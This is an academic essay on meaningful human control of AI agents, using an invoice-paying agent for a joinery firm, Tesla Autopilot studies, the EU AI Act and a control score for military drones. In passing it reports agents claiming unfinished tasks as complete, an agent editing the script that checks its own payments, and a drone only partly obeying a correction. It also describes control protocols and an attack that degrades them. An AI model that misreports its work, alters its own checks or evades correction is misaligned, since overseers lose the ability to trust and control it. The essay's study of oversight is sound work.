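Even a complete list of good reasons may not determine what an agent should do, as when the firm can pay either the merchant who has waited longest or the sole trader who needs the money most, but not both. Kozlovski, writing in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, calls such cases "reasons underdetermination". They differ from ties, because if the two claims were exactly equal, a £10 discount from the merchant would settle the matter, and it clearly does not. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone who must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. More information might not help, because the person may already know everything relevant.

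Kozlovski argues that no existing proposal for tracking deals with this. Restricting tracking to normative reasons does not help, because the reasons that fail to decide between law and the clarinet are already good ones. Moral boundaries exclude some considerations but can leave the conflict between the others unresolved. The proximity scale could always produce an answer if every reason had a numerical value, but the numbers would often be invented. Kozlovski imagines a program that assigns a weight to each aspect of a mutiny and calculates the ideal response for an officer. This objection is a little unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that only the relative position of reasons matters. But an ordering does not help either if two reasons are about equally distal, as the merchant's long wait and the sole trader's need seem to be.

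Tracing is weaker too, because a person may have to answer for a choice that the reasons did not settle. In Kozlovski's example, a meal planner recommends a banana instead of a pear because the banana is creamy. The user asks whether creaminess is better than the pear's sweetness. The planner replies that it isn't, but that creaminess was a reason to choose the banana, so it did. This explains why a banana was acceptable but not why the planner preferred it to the pear. This gap matters more if a system recommends giving an organ to one patient when it could just as reasonably have chosen another. The doctor may be able to check that the system did not rely on a clearly bad reason, which may be enough to decide whether anyone deserves blame. But she cannot justify the choice to the other patient, and the value judgement behind it was not hers.

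A system could detect such cases and pass them to a person, although this would be of limited use if the cases came up constantly. Kozlovski also mentions choosing a more precise version of the criterion, somewhat arbitrarily, and an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Chang holds that when reasons don't settle a choice, people can commit themselves to one option and so create a new reason for it. This seems well suited to software agents if the commitment comes from the principal. Once the owner decides that sole traders get paid first when cash is short, the agent has a reason to track and she has a decision of her own to defend, though she needs somewhere to record it.

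### The secretary agent and the normative agenda

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose a document for this purpose, which they call a normative agenda. Their main example is an agent that sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings for the head of a research group, handling dozens of items an hour.

Over a week the agent declines several meetings, each for a sound reason, such as a full slot or a marginal topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, after the agent has already committed time to journalists and collaborators, so it mostly turns away students who want supervision. The head of the group cares a great deal about mentoring and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but no single refusal reveals it. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript whenever a correspondent has a sensible reason to see it. After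 half a dozen such emails, confidential work is circulating far more widely than she would allow.

Asking her to approve each refusal would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and it might not even help, since each refusal looks right. A periodic review of the overall pattern is too coarse and may come too late for the students. Baum and colleagues conclude that her distal reasons must be in place before the agent acts. A human secretary would pick up many of them from colleagues and could talk through the rest. Nobody can rely on an agent to learn them that way, so she has to make them explicit. The agenda has four parts:

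- Purposes are what the agent should pursue, and which purpose has priority in a conflict.
- Authorization boundaries are the actions, tools, data and people that are in or out of scope, and under what conditions.
- Considerations are the values, duties and norms to weigh when the rules do not settle a case.
- Escalation triggers are conditions under which the agent must hand over to a person, such as uncertainty, novelty, high stakes, or signs of drift across many actions.

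Ordinary permissions cover the second part and some of the fourth. The considerations differ because new facts can reverse them. The agent may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but not if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator of the group. Baum and colleagues doubt that any set of rules could anticipate every such fact, so they ask for an agenda that people can revise and do not expect it to be complete.

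They describe a repeating cycle. In the specification phase, the principal writes the agenda, perhaps trying out a draft in simulation. In the runtime phase, the agent acts under it. In the inspection phase, she reads what the agent did across many actions and revises the agenda. She may find a commitment she held but never stated, or a case where the agent had to choose because the agenda gave no priority. Inspection can also give the people affected a chance to object. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) makes the related point that in creative work with AI, people's reasons often form in response to what the system produces, so tracking only their original intention would miss much of what they want.

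The cycle requires software that can represent reasons without reducing them to a flat list of rules, keep records that a person can read, and apply revisions promptly. Training, limits on the agent's tools and external safeguards must also make the agent follow the agenda. If revising the agenda does not change the agent's behaviour, the agenda is only a record of the principal's intentions.

### An agenda for the invoice agent

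The joinery firm's agenda could fit on half a page:

- Purposes: Pay what the firm owes, to the people it owes, when it can afford to. Wages and tax come before suppliers, and paying the right account matters more than paying on time.
- Authorization boundaries: Read the firm's mail. Pay up to £5,000 per invoice to accounts the firm has paid before. Do not change a supplier's bank details or edit the reconciliation script.
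- Considerations: Late payment hurts sole traders most. The timber merchant gave the firm extra time during a bad winter, and the firm wants to keep its goodwill.
- Escalation triggers: Stop and ask if an account number is new, if a payment would leave less than the next wage bill, if an instruction conflicts with mail the owner may not have seen, or if there is cash for only some of the invoices due.

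If the agent had followed this agenda, it would have stopped at the fraudster's account number, protected the wages and queried the ironmonger's invoice. When the merchant and the sole trader competed for the same cash, it would have asked the owner to choose. If she picked the sole trader and wanted that choice to stand, she could add it as a rule.

Suppose she looks back after three months and finds that sole traders wait an average of 19 days to be paid, while larger suppliers wait only six. The agent has been querying every invoice without an order number. Each query is reasonable on its own, but sole traders seldom use order numbers. This is the secretary agent's problem on a small scale, and no trigger caught it. She adds a line saying that a missing order number is no reason to delay a sole trader the firm already knows. She could find the pattern only because the agent no longer edits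 the script that checks its payments.

### Which objections the agenda meets

Baum and colleagues answer Veluwenkamp by appealing to roles. The head of the research group has a reason to protect her students' time because she is their supervisor, and a reason to keep manuscripts confidential because her institution requires it. Even if confidentiality ultimately rests on reasons that anybody would share, those reasons are part of her agenda because of her position. The agent therefore tracks her reasons, and responsibility follows from her roles.

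This reply seems only partly successful. It shows whose agenda it is, but relies mostly on the principal's role to do so. We would know that a supervisor is responsible for her students even if her agent tracked nothing, so the reply comes close to Veluwenkamp's suggestion of settling responsibility outside the tracking condition. Roles also overlap, since the owner and the bookkeeper may both have a duty to keep the firm from paying fraudsters. Baum and colleagues accept that the reply covers only cases where a principal has a suitable role. They also set aside cases where there are several principals or the principal is an institution, which would exclude many larger firms.

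The agenda handles underdetermination better because it lets the principal record her commitments and lets the agent ask about new cases. But the agent has to recognise when the reasons don't settle a case, and an agent that confidently picks the merchant every time will never ask.

Baum and colleagues also consider moral luck, the problem that our judgements of people seem to depend on things they could not control. Two owners might write the same careful agenda, but only one encounters a kind of fraud that nobody foresaw. People could easily call her agenda inadequate afterwards, and so treat bad luck as a fault. Baum and colleagues reply that a principal owes an explanation however things turn out, and that owing one is different from deserving blame. She may be able to show that the agenda was sound, or that her ignorance was excusable. This answers the charge of unfairness, although,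 as they admit, it changes where luck matters without removing it.

They concede more on the illusion of control. A firm can write an agenda, file regular inspection reports and change nothing about what its agent does. They think their requirements make this easier to spot but do not prevent it. One check is to change a line of the agenda and see whether the agent's behavior changes. If the owner raises the cash reserve for wages and the payments go out as before, she does not have the control that the agenda suggests.

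The hardest objection for a small firm may be the time it takes. Baum and colleagues say that an unsupported principal will fail at this in practice even if the software is sound, and that she needs better tools and protected time. The joinery owner did not open a single invoice on a building site. An agenda would spare her most of the clicks, but she would have to sit down regularly and read what the agent has done. A sole trader who keeps getting paid late could alert her to a problem, but only if he knows whom to ask and she is willing to answer.

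They also judge that current agents probably do not meet the scheme's requirements, and cite tests in which agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. They think deployment should wait where the risks are high and effective oversight depends on such an agenda. Paying a joiner's suppliers is less risky, so the owner could reasonably start with a payment limit well below £5,000 and raise it only if her inspections show that the agent follows the agenda.

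## A person who understands the system and answers for it

An agent could follow the joinery owner's agenda exactly and still leave nobody able to answer for its payments. Suppose she bought the firm with the agent already running, has never learned what it checks, and considers its mistakes the software company's responsibility. The agent may track her reasons well, but by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, it is not under meaningful human control unless somebody else both understands it and accepts responsibility for what it does.

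### From the drunk driver to the pilot

Tracing comes from the ownership half of Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control. On that theory, people take responsibility for the way they decide when they believe, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may judge them for those choices. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons quite well but fails this test because the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a system nobody understands or endorses is in a similar position, however intelligently it behaves.

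The name "tracing" refers to a common way of judging people who lacked control at the crucial moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving, so his responsibility traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead. The joinery owner is a little like the drunk driver. She could not check a bank account from a building site, but she had earlier chosen to approve payments on her phone. How much that choice counts against her depends on what she knew about the risk when she made it.

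With complex machines, several people often make the earlier choice. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems, which pilots normally defer to in a split-second emergency. A pilot can override the system, for example when the pilot of the other aircraft is obviously overriding theirs. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that pilots must find out before they fly whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check and ends up locked into a collision may be responsible for it. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them did the job badly, responsibility may pass to that person. Designers also have a duty to build a system that its users can check without undue difficulty.

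By this standard, the owner should have found out how her agent handles new bank details before giving it access to the firm's account. She would have learned this from a test invoice. If the product made such a test impossible, the company that sold it would bear more of the responsibility for the £4,180.

### When one party knows and another is responsible

Tracing requires a person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven word both requirements fairly leniently. A person need only be "in the position to understand" what the system can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible, so refusing to learn about the system is no excuse. The condition is difficult to meet because the same person must satisfy both requirements.

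In their example, the programmers of a weapon know its limits very well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs but have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends misuse, and the group has all the necessary knowledge between them, but no one meets the tracing condition because no one both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use.

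A rule that makes commanders responsible would not be enough to fix this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a former war crimes prosecutor, Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could switch the weapon off at once. A procedure can require a general to assess all this even if he is unable to. He may also feel less responsible for decisions he makes with a computer's help. Tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, and to identify who should answer for it afterwards.

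The invoice agent could easily have the same problem. Suppose its maker knows that it never checks whether an account number has changed, and the terms of sale say that customers must check every payment. The owner accepts that the payments are her responsibility, but she assumes that any accounting product would detect a changed number. A plain warning during setup would give her the missing knowledge. A group could probably meet the condition too, as long as what its members know reaches whoever makes the decisions. If the bookkeeper knows about the flaw and the owner takes responsibility, but they have never discussed it, the firm still doesn't meet the condition.

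### Matching responsibility to ability

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues translated tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can work on:

1. The system has an explicit moral operating domain. Carmakers already specify the roads and conditions in which their automation works. The moral version adds what the system ought not to do even where it can, just as a hammer can injure someone but shouldn't.
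2. People and software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. A dangerous failure is a driver who thinks the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control.
3. The people who are responsible have the ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect what the software does to the decisions of people who are aware of their responsibility.

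They consider each property necessary, but say that a system could have all four and still not be fully under meaningful human control.

The third property seems the most useful for deciding whether it is fair to hold someone responsible. It uses a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. Authority is what a person is allowed to do. A manager may have the final say over whom to hire, but if she only approves a program's recommendations, she has more authority than ability. Software can have both, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that only humans can be responsible, so any authority given to software must trace back to a responsible person.

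When the fraudulent invoice arrived, the owner had the authority to stop the payment but little ability to tell that she should. Holding her fully responsible would break the rule. Somebody else should bear more of the responsibility unless the product's designers improve the request she sees.

The links in the fourth property run both forward and backward in time. People who make a morally important decision should know at the time that they are responsible for what follows, even if software carries it out. Anyone who later investigates an outcome should be able to find the human decisions that led to it. An investigator can use the log to trace the fraudulent payment to the owner's click, but not to whoever decided to leave the old account number off the screen. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that requiring such links may be stricter than the original tracing condition. The links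 are also hard to maintain when many people and many interacting devices contribute to one result.

### What Tesla drivers accept and what they do

The best evidence of how tracing fails in ordinary use comes from cars. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, leaving out four conducted in German. Both systems steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must supervise. Because Tesla's rules make drivers responsible, the study assessed whether drivers met the tracing condition by examining whether they knew they had to stay alert with both hands on the wheel, were ready to take corrective action, and accepted responsibility.

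Drivers' acceptance of responsibility was the smallest of the problems. Nineteen drivers spoke of keeping control and responsibility, and the only theme that emerged was that they accepted both. One expected to lose in court if he tried to blame Autopilot. However, the analysis kept only themes that at least five drivers mentioned, so a few dissenters could have gone unreported.

Drivers' behavior was less reassuring. Thirty-nine mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel and 13 mentioned one. Some rested a hand on the wheel or jiggled it just enough to register on the sensor. Drivers were generally more prepared to intervene with Full Self-Driving Beta, which Tesla had warned "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", than with Autopilot on a highway. As they came to trust a system, they became less prepared to correct it. Suryana and colleagues concluded that neither system was fully under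 meaningful human control.

On the third property, the drivers remained just as responsible but became less able to act on that responsibility. The interviews cannot show how common this is, because the drivers came largely from online Tesla groups and described their own behaviour. But Gershon, Haus and colleagues (2025) observed something similar directly in *Finding windows of opportunity*, which followed 14 drivers new to partial automation through a month with Autopilot. These drivers learned the sequence of attention reminders and found gaps in which they could do other things.

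The interview study also measured only part of what tracing requires. It assessed drivers' knowledge by whether they knew Tesla's rules, but a driver can know to hold the wheel without knowing which junctions the car handles badly. In a separate interview study, Salehi (2025) found that most users' early understanding of Autopilot was accurate but had gaps about its limits in city driving. Suryana and colleagues assessed only drivers, so they could not rule out that someone at Tesla both understood the system and felt responsible for it, although Tesla's rules suggest that the company did not want that role.

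### Four parties and a chain of agents

The invoice agent involves at least four parties. One company trains the language model, another builds the product around it, the joinery firm deploys the product, and a bookkeeper uses it daily. The model's maker may know how often the model misses a changed detail in a long document, but doesn't know about the timber supplier. The product's maker knows which checks its software runs. The firm's owner knows what a wrong payment would do to her business, and the bookkeeper sees the agent's daily mistakes.

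Nobody needs to know all of this. The owner seems best placed to meet the tracing condition, because she chose to use the agent and can switch it off, but she depends on the two companies to tell her its limits. They also have to keep her informed, because her understanding of the agent may be out of date if an update replaces the model.

Agents that delegate to other agents make this harder. Suppose the invoice agent asks a second agent to verify the new bank details, and the second asks a third to search the web. The third finds the details on a website that the fraudster built, and the invoice agent receives a confirmation. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that long chains can produce an "accountability vacuum", since nobody could reasonably expect the person at the start to audit every agent. Each agent may also pass on a request without questioning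 it.

Tomašev and colleagues would remedy this by making each agent accountable for the work it delegates. The second agent would check the third's results, and the invoice agent would check both the second's work and a signed record that the second had checked the third's. At certain points, which they call liability firebreaks, an agent would have to either assume full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask its human principal for renewed authority. A permanent record would show who delegated what to whom.

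This would provide much of the backward link that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want. The forward link is more doubtful. A person or company would have to cover any liability an agent assumed, but a company can promise to cover losses without understanding what caused them, as insurers often do. Stopping to ask the owner brings in a responsible person, but she can make a sensible decision only if she learns from the request that the confirmation is based on a single website.

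### The moral crumple zone

A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The term comes from a 2019 paper by Madeleine Clare Elish and refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Tomašev and colleagues worry that organisations will put human experts into delegation chains "merely to absorb liability".

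Suppose the joinery owner tires of approving payments and hands the job to the bookkeeper. He gets thirty requests a day on the same uninformative screen and cannot change the agent's settings. Nobody has told him what the agent fails to check, but his job description now says he is responsible for all payments. When the next fraud succeeds, his name will be in the log. Some responsibility can be traced back to the owner's choice of this arrangement, but the bookkeeper made no such choice.

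Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a grimmer case, in which a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot and says that all of them will be shot if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility goes back to the captain, who set up the choice. The bookkeeper's options are far less grim, but someone else designed them too, and investigators who look only at his click will miss that person.

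Such investigations may well stop there. Suryana and colleagues cite several studies in which people held drivers of partially automated cars disproportionately accountable for collisions, even when the system's limits gave them little chance to respond. Some overseers do deserve blame, as the bookkeeper would have if the screen had shown him both account numbers and he had ignored the difference. Whether a person is a supervisor or a crumple zone depends on what they could have noticed and changed, whatever their job description says.

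### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues hold that the principal owes an explanation when an agent causes harm, even if everyone involved took reasonable care. They call this "strict moral answerability", an idea developed by one of them, Maximilian Kiener. It is strict because it does not depend on fault, much as some legal offences do not require intention or negligence.

The people whose interests the principal was supposed to protect are entitled to demand an answer from her. If her secretary agent exposes a collaborator's confidential draft, she owes the collaborator an answer. She might justify or excuse what happened, or show that the harm fell outside her role. If she can do none of these, she can acknowledge the harm and apologise. She becomes open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse it.

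The philosopher David Shoemaker's view that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement leads to an objection. If the principal's instructions were flawless and the leak was unforeseeable, she has nothing to reconsider and had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against the leak, so she has nothing to answer for. Kiener replies that although she had no chance to stop this particular leak, she did have an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against them.

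The reply is persuasive for familiar dangers. Anyone who lets an agent make payments should guard against fraud, even if the next fraudster uses a trick nobody has seen. The reply is weaker for new kinds of harm, and whether a harm counts as new depends largely on how broadly one describes the kind. A description as broad as "sending money to the wrong person" would cover almost anything that could go wrong with a payment.

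Strict answerability also guarantees only that there is someone to ask. Baum and colleagues say that people keep their right to an answer even if the principal cannot reconstruct what her agent considered. But if the joinery owner can only tell an unpaid supplier that she doesn't know why the agent did it, the supplier learns very little, and the owner may begin to look like a crumple zone herself. Baum and colleagues reduce this danger by making the provider answerable when the software fails to follow reasonable instructions. They don't treat responsibility as a fixed quantity to be divided, so the owner and the provider can both be fully answerable. That helps the supplier only if the provider responds, and someone who understands the agent is still needed.

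### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law turns part of this into a duty. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category defined in Article 6 that includes many tools for hiring. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
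- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop.

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

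These rules closely match the knowledge half of tracing, and the power to override or stop a system gives overseers some of the authority their responsibility requires. The rules do less to ensure that any overseer feels responsible. The division of duties could reproduce the split between programmers and commanders if a provider supplies thorough documentation and a deployer assigns oversight to someone with no time to read it. Baum and colleagues leave open whether deploying an agent that cannot reliably work under a normative agenda would breach Article 14, because the answer depends on the case.

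As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties from August 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring, and a year later to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so firms should check the version in force. Paying a joinery's suppliers is probably not a high-risk use. In that case, Article 14 would not entitle the owner to an agent she can understand, and she would have to ask the company that sells it what the agent does not check.

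## Whether control comes in degrees

Suppose the seller truthfully tells the joinery owner that the agent now compares every account number with the one on file, but misses about one change in ten on scanned invoices. Does she have meaningful control over her payments, most of it, or none?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to treat meaningful human control as either present or absent. They present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, so a system that fails to track human reasons does not qualify, however efficient it is. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio made what they call a "subtle but substantial" change by treating the two conditions as criteria for judging how far a given system achieves meaningful human control, and how far it could.

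This is more useful to an engineer, who may have to choose between two designs that both fall short. But it does not show that control itself comes in degrees. An examiner can measure how close a candidate came to passing without treating a narrow fail as a partial pass.

### Grades of responsiveness

The theory behind tracking already contains grades. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish three:

- Strong responsiveness: whenever there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the person recognises it and acts on it.
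- Moderate responsiveness: the standard for guidance control, which asks for a sensible pattern in the reasons recognised but action on only one.
- Weak responsiveness: there is at least one possible situation in which the person has a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it.

They chose the moderate grade because the strong one would excuse anyone who knowingly does wrong, while the weak one would count someone as having control who responds to one strange reason but to no similar ones. The objection to the strong grade doesn't apply to software, since nobody is deciding whether to excuse an invoice agent, so the owner can reasonably want her agent as close to the strong grade as she can get it.

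Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, argued for a finer scale, which grades a person's reactivity by how much the actual situation would have to change before the person acted on a sufficient reason. In their example, Marcia and Thomas each promise to collect you from the airport, and neither turns up. Marcia is depressed and had trouble getting off the couch. Thomas was watching a film he had already seen many times. Either would have left home if the building had been on fire, so both meet the minimum for responsibility. But Thomas would also have come if the television had been a little duller, whereas Marcia would have needed something as drastic as the fire. On their scale, Thomas is therefore more responsible than Marcia and more to blame.

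Coates and Swenson grade receptivity separately. In their example, Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a convenience store, and a sign about security cameras would have stopped either of them. Coates and Swenson still consider Alexandra less responsible than Davis, because a young teenager is sensitive to a narrower range of reasons and handles them less intelligibly.

The range of reasons an agent responds to is easy to apply to software, but the smallest change that would make it react is a poor guide to control. Two agents might both pay a disputed invoice. The first would have held it if the supplier had put the word "dispute" in the subject line, but reacts to no other sign of a dispute. The second misses this particular email, but would have reacted to a phone note, a credit note, a short delivery, or almost any other sign. The first agent needed the smaller change,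 yet the second is clearly more responsive. For a measure of control, how many of the relevant situations an agent reacts to matters more than how close the nearest one is.

Grading people also differs from grading agents in how poor responsiveness affects blame. Marcia's poor responsiveness reduces her blame, but an owner who knowingly uses an agent that ignores disputes is more to blame for the result. Coates and Swenson discuss a similar case within one person, a racist who has dulled his own sense of moral reasons through years of hateful thinking. They don't think this substantially reduces his responsibility, because he brought it on himself. So a score for an agent's responsiveness cannot also be used as a score for its owner's responsibility.

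### A threshold, a scale, or both

According to Coates and Swenson, Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility purely as a threshold and allow degrees only of blameworthiness. Someone could take the same view of control. Some improvements seem to add no control, such as giving a brighter bulb to a person who fires a weapon each time a light bulb flashes. A scale also makes evasion easier, because a government that only had to report its degree of control over its weapons could always report a small one.

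But under a pure threshold, designers get no credit for improving a system that still fails, and have no reason to improve one that has passed. A threshold is also hard to define without referring to a quantity that varies. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, for example, suggest a threshold of reliability, which comes in degrees even if the word "control" applies only above the threshold.

Coates and Swenson hold that there is a minimum anyone must meet to be responsible at all, and that there are degrees above it. Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, also accepts that some actions are free and others are not, and adds that an action is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive to reasons in performing it.

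The mixed view seems the most useful for software agents. Whether to let an agent pay suppliers is a yes-or-no decision, so the owner needs a minimum standard. Once the agent has met it, she still has to decide how large a payment limit to set, which can depend on how far the agent exceeds the minimum. The minimum should vary with what is at stake. For example, an agent that misses one changed account in ten on scanned invoices may be good enough to pay for sandpaper but not for a lorryload of oak.

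### What can vary

At least five things could differ between one agent and another:

- The range of reasons: how many of the relevant human reasons the agent responds to. *CARE Drive* (2026) tests this in driving models.
- The range of circumstances: whether it still responds when the invoice is a scan, or in German, or one of 80 that arrive together.
- Reliability: how often it responds correctly within that range.
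- Time: how long anyone has to stop or reverse an action.
- Understanding: how well the responsible person knows what the agent will and won't do.

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) suggests that some of these improve with use, because users learn what a system can do and a system that learns can come to follow human reasons better. The Tesla drivers' growing complacency and Matthias's worry about machines that keep learning are reasons for some caution, since experience could raise reliability while lowering understanding. Calvert also describes an earlier model for automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control.

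The owner might have to choose between two products, here called Swift and Steady. Her list has ten reasons for holding a payment.

| | Swift | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons it responds to | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Circumstances | PDFs, scans and plain emails | PDFs only |
| Reliability within that range | 95% | 99% |
| Time to stop a payment | None | 24 hours |
| Owner's understanding | A rough outline | Every rule it follows |

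Swift is ahead on two rows and Steady on three, but this count does not determine which is ahead overall, because the rows may not matter equally. The two products are not tied either. If they were, raising Swift's reliability to 96% would put it ahead overall, and it clearly does not.

One agent certainly gives more control than another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. This rule gives only a partial ordering, because it cannot rank some pairs, such as Swift and Steady. The same problem can arise within a single row. If one agent responds to duplicates and disputes, and another to new account numbers and the wage bill, each responds to two reasons, but neither responds to the other's.

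A partial ordering is still useful. A version of Swift that held every payment for a day would rank outright above the present version, so the owner knows what to ask the seller for. She may also be able to rank the two products for a particular job. If her main fear is losing a large sum to fraud, the 24-hour hold may decide her choice. If small suppliers keep complaining about wrongly handled disputes, she might prefer Swift. The weights then depend on her purpose, and another firm could reasonably rank the products the other way round.

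### Control and autonomy

The agent's autonomy level, which is how much it does without human involvement, is not one of the five dimensions. When the owner approved the fraudulent invoice from a building site, the agent had little autonomy over payments, and she had little control over them. An agent that pays known accounts by itself, follows her agenda and holds each payment for a day would have more autonomy and leave her with more control.

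Mecacci and Santoni de Sio likewise hold that a car could be under more human control even with less human driving, because designers, policy-makers and wider society can exert control through roads, rules and software.

That explanation leaves open who gains the control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that control is always relative to a person or group and to a level, and that someone can lose it at a low level and keep it at a higher one. A car that enforces traffic law against its driver may be under more human control overall but less control by the driver. The joinery owner could give up control of single payments and keep control of the monthly budget, or most of the control could pass to the company that writes the software.

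The opposing view is that there is a trade-off between autonomy and control. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for organisations that use agents, holds that as autonomy rises, human control becomes less direct, actions become harder to reverse, and failures harder to contain. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) reports a similar argument, that risks to people rise steadily with autonomy and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

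Current products give this view some support. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that browser agents work at the two highest of its five autonomy levels and offer few chances to intervene while a task is running. Twenty of the 30 agents had documented ways to pause or stop them, and five had a mode for watching critical actions live. The survey recorded which features existed but did not record whether a user could stop an agent in time.

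Much of the conflict seems to come from how companies build these products. More autonomy tends to leave the owner less time to intervene, because an agent that doesn't have to wait for anyone usually acts right away. But a 24-hour hold restores that time without requiring the owner to approve each action. The owner can also limit what the agent can do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* follows earlier work in separating autonomy from agency, which depends in practice on the tools an agent has. The owner could leave an agent alone for a month if its only payment tool blocked payments to unfamiliar accounts.

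The objection is stronger for open-ended tasks. A hold works for payments because they are separate actions that someone can cancel. An agent that negotiates with a supplier over two weeks creates expectations with every message, and cancelling the last message does not undo the expectations created by earlier ones. High autonomy and high control can be combined, but this takes deliberate design, and for some tasks nobody may know how to do it.

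Some measures of progress reward autonomy directly. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, propose an Agentic Oversight Index for personal agents:

AOI = U − λP

U is the net value the agent delivers, on a scale from −1 to 1. P is the burden of human oversight compared with doing the task by hand, and λ sets how heavily that burden counts. If U is 0.6, λ is 0.5 and P is 0.4, the index is 0.4. If the owner then stops reading the agent's reports and P drops to 0.1, the index rises to 0.55, as long as U stays the same. The measured value of U might well stay the same, because a fraud she no longer looks for will not reduce her satisfaction until she discovers it.

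Wu and colleagues want users to keep the authority to revise goals and withdraw delegation at every autonomy level, so they are not recommending that users neglect oversight. Their index is a useful measure of how little effort a person needs to get good results. But it counts oversight only as effort that lowers the score, so a high score is not evidence of control.

### The Control Quality Score

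Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposed a score meant to measure control itself. The Control Quality Score, published in March 2026, is for military agents built on language models. It combines six measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Interpretation: how closely the agent's reading of its instructions matches what the operator meant.
- Correction: how much the agent's behaviour changes after a correction, compared with the change the operator intended.
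- Belief: how closely the agent's confidence in key assessments matches the operator's.
- Irreversibility: how much is left of a budget for actions that are hard to undo.
- Freshness: how recently the operator last confirmed what the agent is doing.
- Coherence: what share of a group of agents respond properly and act consistently with their orders.

The score at any moment is the lowest of the six. Above 0.8, the mission continues as normal. Between 0.6 and 0.8, operators check the agents more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and between 0.2 and 0.4 they need explicit authorisation for each one. Below 0.2, they go into a safe state, for example by returning to base. Software outside the agent enforces these limits, so the agent's own reasoning cannot override them.

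Sahoo illustrates the score with eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data, three drones believe in a target that does not exist, and the score falls to 0.64. Five minutes later, the commander tells the drones to ignore the target. One drone acknowledges the order but redirects only 40% of its sensor time. The score falls to 0.58, which restricts every drone to reversible actions. The commander then resets the beliefs of the drone that only partly complied, and by minute 45 the score is back to 0.86.

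This invented scenario shows how the rules fit together, but not that the score would detect a real loss of control. Sahoo says the six measures still need calibrating against data, and the scenario's arithmetic shows how much calibration matters. The noncompliant drone's correction measure is 0.67, which implies that Sahoo divided its 40% response by a target of 60%. The correction figures elsewhere in the scenario fit a target of 100%, which would have made the measure 0.40, on the edge of the band in which each action needs authorisation.

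The irreversibility component is awkward because it falls as an agent uses its budget, even if every action was correct. Once the agent has spent 40% of the budget, the component stands at 0.6, and any further spending pushes the whole score into the band that allows only reversible actions. If the joinery owner gave her agent £20,000 a month under this measure, it would stop soon after paying £8,000 of valid invoices. A shrinking budget is a sensible reason to check in with someone, but it is weak evidence of how much control she has over the next payment.

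When a low score triggers restrictions, an enemy can lower the score on purpose so that the drones restrict themselves. Sahoo calls this attack "denial-of-governance". Similarly, someone with a grudge against the joinery could send odd invoices until the agent stopped paying anybody. Sahoo suggests varying the thresholds and keeping them secret, which would make the attack harder but would also make the agent harder for its owner to understand.

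The six components cover much of the tracking condition but little of the tracing condition. Sahoo handles responsibility separately, by assigning duties to developers, procurement agencies, commanders, regulators and international bodies. The score could therefore be 1 even if nobody met the tracing condition.

Sahoo wants to ask how good human control over a system is now, and whether that is sufficient for the context, instead of asking whether the system has meaningful human control. Judging whether control is sufficient still requires a threshold, and the five response levels are a practical version of the mixed view.

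### Combining the components

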